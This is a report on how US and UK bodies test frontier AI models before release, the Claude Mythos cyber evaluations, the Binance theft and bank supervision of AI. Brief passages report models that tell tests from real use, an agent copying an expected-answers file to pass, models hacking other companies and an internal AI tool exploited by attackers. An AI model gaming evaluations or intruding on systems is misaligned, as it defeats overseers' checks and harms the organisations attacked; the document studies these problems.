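# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release, and the Risks in Health, Finance and Defence That It Does Not Reach

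## How governments test AI models before release, and what power the tests give them

Pre-release testing, which official documents also call "pre-deployment evaluation", is the evaluation of an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but since late 2023 a few governments have set up bodies that do some of it too. The two best known are the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISSI, part of the Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026. Since an executive order that autumn, US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence, not AI beyond human ability. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute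 until February 2025. Both are state testers, meaning government bodies that test AI models, usually with no power to block a release.

Government testers focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained network alone, while a nurse or a loan officer works with a system, meaning the model plus the data, instructions, software and people around it. Some systems are agents, which produce text and also take actions, such as sending payments or running programs. Several organisations usually handle a model before it affects anyone. A developer trains it, a vendor builds a product with it, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses that product in its own work.

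Governments also have older ways of dealing with products, most of which apply after release. A sector regulator, such as a bank supervisor or a medicines and devices agency, has legal powers over one industry. Post-market surveillance means collecting reports about a product in use and acting on them. A public body can also set a purchasing condition, which a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. How much governments need these tools depends on how much pre-release testing can do.

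### From agreement to release

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, describes the remit of its testing center in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the center and a developer. The center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the US abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. The remit does not include medical error, unfair lending or wrongly refused insurance claims.

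In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the office since it began under President Biden, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The new agreements therefore brought the number of developers to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change for an administration that had previously put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

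Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the evaluators access to a model that the public cannot yet use. NIST reports that developers frequently provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that catch what the training misses. Removing them helps evaluators learn what the model can do, because a refusal hides an ability that a determined criminal might later unlock. However, the evaluators are then testing a version that ordinary customers will not use, and testing it without the records, instructions and staff that will be present in a workplace.

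In a typical cybersecurity test, evaluators give the model a piece of flawed software or a practice network and record how far it gets in breaking in. For biology and chemistry, they might ask the model for the troubleshooting help a weapon-maker would need and have specialists grade the answers. Staff from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's wording does not make clear how many took place before release, since the agreements also cover assessment afterwards.

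Finally, the evaluators report privately to the developer. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The developer can retrain the model, tighten a filter, postpone the launch or change nothing, and it alone picks the release date. CAISI does not give or refuse permission. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, Garance Burke contrasts this with car testing, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards.

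So state testers rely mainly on persuasion to turn a test result into action before harm occurs. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides some evidence of how well this works. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, on hazards that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate fix that the company attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form of policy, and only one case involved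 binding action.

That 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. State testers normally give feedback privately, so a developer that patched a model after a call from CAISSI, without announcing it, would count as not having responded. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether one of these developers has fixed a reported defect would find no public response, just as the researchers found none.

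### A second track in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order creates a testing process alongside CAISI's, and also includes measures for defending banks and other infrastructure. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

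The order then calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners. They receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A developer could offer much less than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the release to trusted partners may come sooner. The same section rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

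In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outsider has the standing to catch a mistake. The order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes that NIST publish the criteria for partners and that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, act as outside assessors. This would take extra time and money, but Liu argues that the cost is manageable because the centers already have defence contracts and secure facilities. The proposal would make the cyber benchmark more credible but not broader, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice but could not hack anything would remain outside the order.

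The framework was ready by August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, from three unnamed sources, that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would see the details. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those at a review meeting on 4 August. It also quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right had also asked for publication, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework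 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There may be good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since attackers could learn from a published one what to look for, and developers could learn what to train on. These reasons apply less to the review procedure. A bank that wants to use a reviewed model cannot find out what the review covered unless the developer explains it, and the order provides for nondisclosure terms.

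The government took its firmest action of the summer under export law. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, and then worked with the company on their security, Forlini reports. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The word "voluntary" therefore needs some qualification, because a developer that knows the Commerce Department can restrict its product has a reason to cooperate. But export law is meant for security threats and foreign access, so it is of little use against a model that misreads a patient's chart.

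In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with the president. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the four-point pact centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the pact as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other governance questions open. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The signatories also differ from the five companies that have agreements with CAISSI, which include Microsoft but not Meta or Nvidia.

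The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired that person within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Gizmodo had reported in June that CAISI's public reporting was in doubt, and that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

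In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to the White House science director and the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money, and both could be right. Because the reports are no longer public, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was changed as it was passed to more senior officials.

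More proposals may follow. The president has asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and a task force under the director of national intelligence has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive.

### The British institute

AISI has more money but also lacks compulsory powers. When the British government launched the institute in November 2023, it said that AISI was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not certify any system as safe. Developers give it access voluntarily. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the question of a legal duty remains open.

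The argument for a legal duty to give testers access is that they should not have to depend on companies' permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, which set the terms of access. The paper is chiefly about private evaluators, who face very short deadlines and disputes over what they may publish, but a government institute without a legal right of access depends on that goodwill too. The argument against a duty is that companies can share more when they cooperate voluntarily. A company might show a partner its model without safeguards and discuss its internal concerns, but show a regulator only what the law requires.

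In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It would contribute its expertise to shared standards and best practice, which might later inform formal standards. AISI also warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development, when the developer is already running the model inside the company. A test shortly before launch comes too late for those risks. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models.

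The European Union has made some model evaluation compulsory, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. According to the parts of the law quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess "catastrophic risks". The auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, not whether a particular product is fit for a particular hospital.

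### Which models and products escape

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it only afterwards, according to NIST. By then other people had copies, which neither Z.ai nor the government could recall or fix if the assessment found a weakness. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the August framework would exempt open-weight models. Open models were less capable than the best American ones at that point, but the exemption becomes harder to defend as they catch up, because nobody can hold back an open model after its release.

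Small vendors' products escape routine government testing for a different reason. A company that sells note-taking software to clinics may build it on a model that CAISSI has tested, but that test took place before the company added its own instructions, connected patient records and decided which warnings a doctor would see.

CAISSI's tests do not cover narrow tools. A program that predicts how many days of nursing care an elderly patient will need is not a frontier model, and it has no ability in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry for CAISSI to measure. Its errors can still deprive a patient of weeks of treatment. Several of the cases below involve such tools, and more funding for CAISSI under its present remit would make no difference to them.

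Even a frontier model that went through every step can later differ from the version that was tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which reviewed practice up to December 2025, found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors new access. It also found that the documents developers publish with a new model vary widely in how they describe outside testing and often leave out the methods. Most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are good enough, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

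The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts, found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the tests. CAISI has written about these loopholes in a research post on cheating in agent evaluations. For example, an agent told to fix a program may find the file of expected answers and copy from it, so its score does not show whether it can fix the program.

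A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test will look safer than it is, and a model that does well on tidy exam questions may look more competent than it proves to be with a confused patient. Tests are least reliable for estimating how often a model will do something, such as mislead a nurse, and more reliable for showing what it is able to do. If a model breaks into a practice network under supervision, it can break into at least some networks, whoever uses it later. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't.

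### Why test before release at all

Early testing is still useful because one developer's model, along with any defect in it, may end up in the products of hundreds of vendors and the daily work of thousands of deployers. If a state tester finds the defect before release, the developer can repair it once for all of them. If nobody finds it before release, each hospital, bank and ministry must discover it alone, and most will lack the staff to do so.

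Deployers also cannot repeat the most valuable tests. They do not receive versions with the safeguards removed, they have no classified knowledge of how weapons programmes or hostile hackers work, and a community bank should not be building a test for nerve agents. A specialised government team with early access is almost the only body that can test for hazards that depend mostly on the model's own abilities. The Belfer Center paper recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, rather than abandoning outside evaluation.

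A pre-release test is therefore more useful for some kinds of harm than for others. The cases that follow come from health, finance, defence, public purchasing and European law. No agency has a common standard for assessing them, so this report uses three questions of its own.

1. Would the risk show in a test of the model alone? The ability to write working attack code would. A wrong dose that results from out-of-date hospital records would not, because the records are not part of the model.
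2. Would the tester have had access? This depends on who made the model, whether that company had an agreement, and whether the version under test is the one people later used.
3. Could someone with power have acted on the result? That person may be the developer, an export official, a sector regulator or a buyer who can refuse to sign. If the tester keeps the result private, several of them will never hear of it.

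GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 differ under this scheme, although both are large general-purpose models whose hacking ability a test could measure. Anthropic, which makes Mythos 5, had an agreement with CAISSI, and the Commerce Department used a legal instrument against the company. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, was not among the five developers with agreements, and CAISSI assessed the model only after its release, when nobody could take it back.

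## A model able to find software flaws, and the banks exposed to it

Pre-release testing had the most to offer in the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because the danger was an ability of the model itself, which a tester could measure without knowing anything about a particular bank. Anthropic and AISI both measured it before any general release, and Anthropic held the model back. The banks still had a great deal of repair work, which neither tester could do for them.

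### What the tests measured

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), staff had spent the previous few weeks using it to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers. Working mostly without human guidance, it found thousands, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in widely used video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model could often also write code to exploit the flaws it found.

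An outside measurement was useful because a company selling a model has reasons to make it sound remarkable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results of two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

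The second kind of test is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed another simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further.

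These networks were easier targets than a bank. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems that an attacker has already entered. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The large banks that worried most about Mythos are presumably better defended, at least in their main systems, so the most detailed public test did not show whether the model could successfully attack them. The institute plans to add active monitoring and live response to future simulations.

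The figures also went out of date within weeks. On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 AISI had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*), though this may have been a single jump.

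Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, relays one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because it means a second company had a model of similar ability within weeks.

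### Who could use it, and who decided

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners for defensive work, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Before selling models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less capable model.

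JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations, so more banks may have had access.

Accounts differ on how much the government had to do with the restriction. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, attributes it to Anthropic's internal testing. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions only continuing discussions with officials. On either account the company consented, and nobody has pointed to a legal power that would have forced it to. AISI published its results after Anthropic announced the restriction, so their publication cannot have prompted it.

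Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Epoch AI describes it as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. The Commerce Department then placed it and one other model under export controls until 30 June. By 6 October Anthropic had replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for, and had moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

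### The warnings to the banks

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar future models and were taking precautions.

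Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Hassett confirmed the meeting on the record. He said the bankers were in town anyway and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with them. The administration was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the warning was unrelated to that dispute.

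Other central banks acted in the same week. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England was planning to meet bank and insurance executives to ask how they were preparing. AISI referred British organisations to the government's National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the Cyber Essentials scheme for protection against common attacks. The two bodies had recently published joint advice on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for it.

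Officials can give a private warning quickly and speak more frankly than in a published notice, but the warning reaches few people. A community bank could read Anthropic's announcement that day, but it was not at the Treasury meeting and learned of it from the press. Such a bank may run the same operating systems and browsers as Citigroup, with far fewer people to update them.

### From a known flaw to a repaired bank

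Finding a flaw makes people safer only once it is repaired, and the repair involves several parties. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, who writes a patch. Any supplier that has built the software into its own product must then issue an update. The bank checks that the update does not break anything and installs it. A delay at any step leaves the bank exposed, and once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn what it repaired.

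In April much of this work remained. Maintainers had patched the flaws that Anthropic described openly. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the flaw before then. It promised to publish details once a fix was in place.

Some of the exposure was outside the banks' own systems. Bloomberg points out that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution. However, one involved a web browser flaw that could let a hacker's site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Even a bank with perfect internal security cannot patch its customers' browsers or the software a supplier runs for it. When many banks share a supplier, one late update exposes them all.

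Neither Anthropic's tests nor those of the AI Security Institute (AISI) could measure how exposed each bank is, because that depends on the software it runs and how quickly it installs updates. AISI instead gave general advice to apply security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. Bank supervisors have more power than AISI to get banks to follow this advice. They already require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks, but that capital covers losses and doesn't fix software flaws.

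Holding back Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders only a short head start. AISI expected other developers to build models with the same abilities, and in its report of 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it already compared Mythos with GPT-5.5. The value of the head start depended on how many patches banks and their suppliers installed during it, and there is no public count of those.

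### A clearinghouse for flaws

The 2 June executive order that set up the voluntary testing framework also addresses the repair problem more directly. The text published in the Federal Register divides the defensive work as follows.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | 30 days |
| CISA, part of Homeland Security | Issue directives on defending civilian federal systems, expand services that support AI-enabled defence, and help agencies, states and operators such as community banks and rural hospitals to get security tools | 30 days |
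| Department of War (the Defense Department) and the Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and national security systems | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether federal grants can fund AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

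CISA's help for small operators can include access to covered frontier models, which would partly correct the imbalance of April. But CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, not banks. The order also gives the Federal Reserve no task, although its examiners know the banks' operations well.

The clearinghouse is meant to keep defenders from duplicating each other's work. If twenty companies use AI tools to scan the same free software, its volunteer maintainers may receive twenty reports of one flaw and miss a worse one. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, ranks them and helps distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary.

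K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) records that the administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. This was twelve days after the deadline for forming it. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to receive reports of flaws from several industries, rank them and coordinate checks, and that it would use the government's existing powers and resources. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* connects the launch to a broader federal push for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer before telling the public.

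Reports differ on who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. According to CyberScoop, the Treasury manages it, which fits the wording of the order. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified an agency, and that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. A list of unrepaired flaws in essential software would be valuable to a thief, and the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

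At the launch, Hsiao (2026) reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts' main question was whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed. A month later, experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, although the program could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help a bank that faces hundreds of updates and needs to know which few are urgent. The White House's announcement did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired, so readers cannot tell from it whether repairs have become faster.

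Banks do not have to act on Gold Eagle's warnings, but bank supervisors could require them to. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says federal banking agencies may refer to Gold Eagle in future guidance on how banks manage flaws. Examiners could then ask banks about its warnings. At the launch, however, it was not yet clear how a bank would join.

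### The theft from Binance

The year's largest theft from a financial company followed a different route. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The date comes from an FBI alert quoted by Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor.

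Binance published its own account on 3 November. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) traces the attack to June, when an employee who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials. But by then the hackers had learned who worked on the team that develops the exchange's wallets, the software that holds customers' cryptocurrency.

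In September one of the hackers posed as a project director and approached a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. After interviews with a fake company, the engineer downloaded a work assignment containing malicious code, which gave the hackers control of the engineer's computer. In October they used that computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools, and they then drained the funds through a third engineer's computer.

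In June the AI coding tool was only the bait, and the employee could have clicked on a false advertisement for any program. An AI system became part of the attack itself in October. These details support a narrower claim than Landymore's headline, which blames "vibe coding", or writing software by telling an AI model what to produce.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the use of the victim's AI rather than the attackers'. On 20 October the hackers used the internal tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal says that none of the other elements required a model: tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy code. Segal's company sells a product that detects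 suspicious activity in video calls, but this argument does not promote it.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on how AI helps attackers. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," Zhao said after the theft, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). This may be true of hacking in general, and AISI's results support it, but it is a weaker explanation of this theft because Zhao does not identify a step for which the hackers needed AI. Landymore speculates that they may have used it for the fake company's personal photos and videos, but there is no evidence that they did.

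A test like AISI's would have missed most of this attack, because AISI's simulations begin once the attacker is inside the network, and the Binance hackers spent months deceiving people to get inside. Segal's list also doesn't include an undiscovered software flaw of the kind that Mythos finds and Gold Eagle ranks, so faster patching would probably not have stopped the hackers.

The internal AI tool is the part that a model test might conceivably have covered. Testers can measure how easily a model follows malicious instructions, and a more resistant model might have slowed the hackers down. But the hackers were working from a real employee's computer, so their requests may have looked like the ordinary engineering work the tool was meant to help with. Binance decided what the tool could access, whose requests it would accept and which actions needed a second person's approval. A developer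 or state tester examining the underlying model would not have seen those settings.

Binance was also responsible for the remedies. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. It also promised to spend more on AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Segal recommends two cheaper measures. The first is that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. The second is that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while looking for another job, because an employee who fears punishment may stay silent while the hackers carry on.

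A more relevant test would have given a friendly team control of one engineer's computer to see how much further access it could gain through the internal AI tool. Binance could have run this test itself or hired outsiders. Government testers could not have run it before the model's release because the tool did not yet exist.

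## Generative AI inside banks: what US examiners can ask for

A US bank that built an internal AI tool like Binance's would have to answer an examiner's questions about it. Bank examiners are government employees who can inspect a bank's records and question its staff without its consent, whereas CAISI and AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. Federal examiners work for three agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks with state agencies.

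These agencies have long had guidance on the mathematical models banks use, but it is poorly suited to generative AI, which produces text, code or images. They removed generative AI from that guidance in April 2026 and have since been working out what examiners should ask instead.

### How banks check their models

A typical bank model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will not repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If the estimates are too low across thousands of loans, the bank loses money, perhaps years later. Banks try to catch such errors early through a routine called model risk management.

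The bank keeps an inventory of its models that records what each one is for. The people who build a model test it, for example on loans from years they left out when building it. Validators who had no part in the work then examine its assumptions and data and compare its estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would adjust the model, rebuild it or limit its use. Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, because one built on data from good years may fail in a recession.

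The validators' work is wasted if managers can ignore it. Supervisors therefore look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing to get them fixed.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out this approach in April 2011, in guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently and review each one at least once a year. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 was officially guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

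### What the agencies changed in April

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but gives banks more room to decide how much of each they need. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If little depends on a model's output, a bank can judge the model immaterial and only list it and watch for changes.

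The agencies also wrote that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act when poor management of model risk amounts to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal standard for dangerous banking. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Older kinds of AI remain in scope. A bank therefore has federal guidance on how to validate a machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud, but not a generative AI chatbot that customers use to ask about those payments.

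There were good technical reasons for the exclusion. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A bank can check such an estimate, for example a default rate, against later defaults. A summary of a loan file is not a quantitative estimate, and no later event would prove it right or wrong. A generative model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a vendor updates the model often, a validation finished in March may describe a version the bank no longer uses in April.

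### Examiners start asking

In March 2021 the agencies and two other regulators asked the public how financial institutions used and controlled AI, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). In May 2026 the OCC warned in a risk report that AI was making fraud and hacking easier, and Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the warning as a sign of guidance to come. In a speech that month, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged that banks were relying on existing frameworks and said "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

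By early summer the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that examiners asked what technical limits a bank had put on its AI, how people reviewed the output, and whether anyone could shut a system down in an emergency. The bank had to identify the staff with the power to step in and show a written backup plan. Examiners paid particular attention to lending, identity checks and screening customers against sanctions lists.

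They also asked whether AI tools were using information without permission. An assistant that searches a bank's files to answer an employee's question may include a customer's medical bills or a confidential merger document in its answer. As with Binance's internal tool, whether this can happen depends on the access the company has given the assistant.

The agencies were mainly gathering facts and did not prescribe practices. However, a bank that has to name the person who can switch off its lending system must first make sure someone has that authority. Answering the questions may therefore have led some banks to improve their controls, though there is no public record of the answers.

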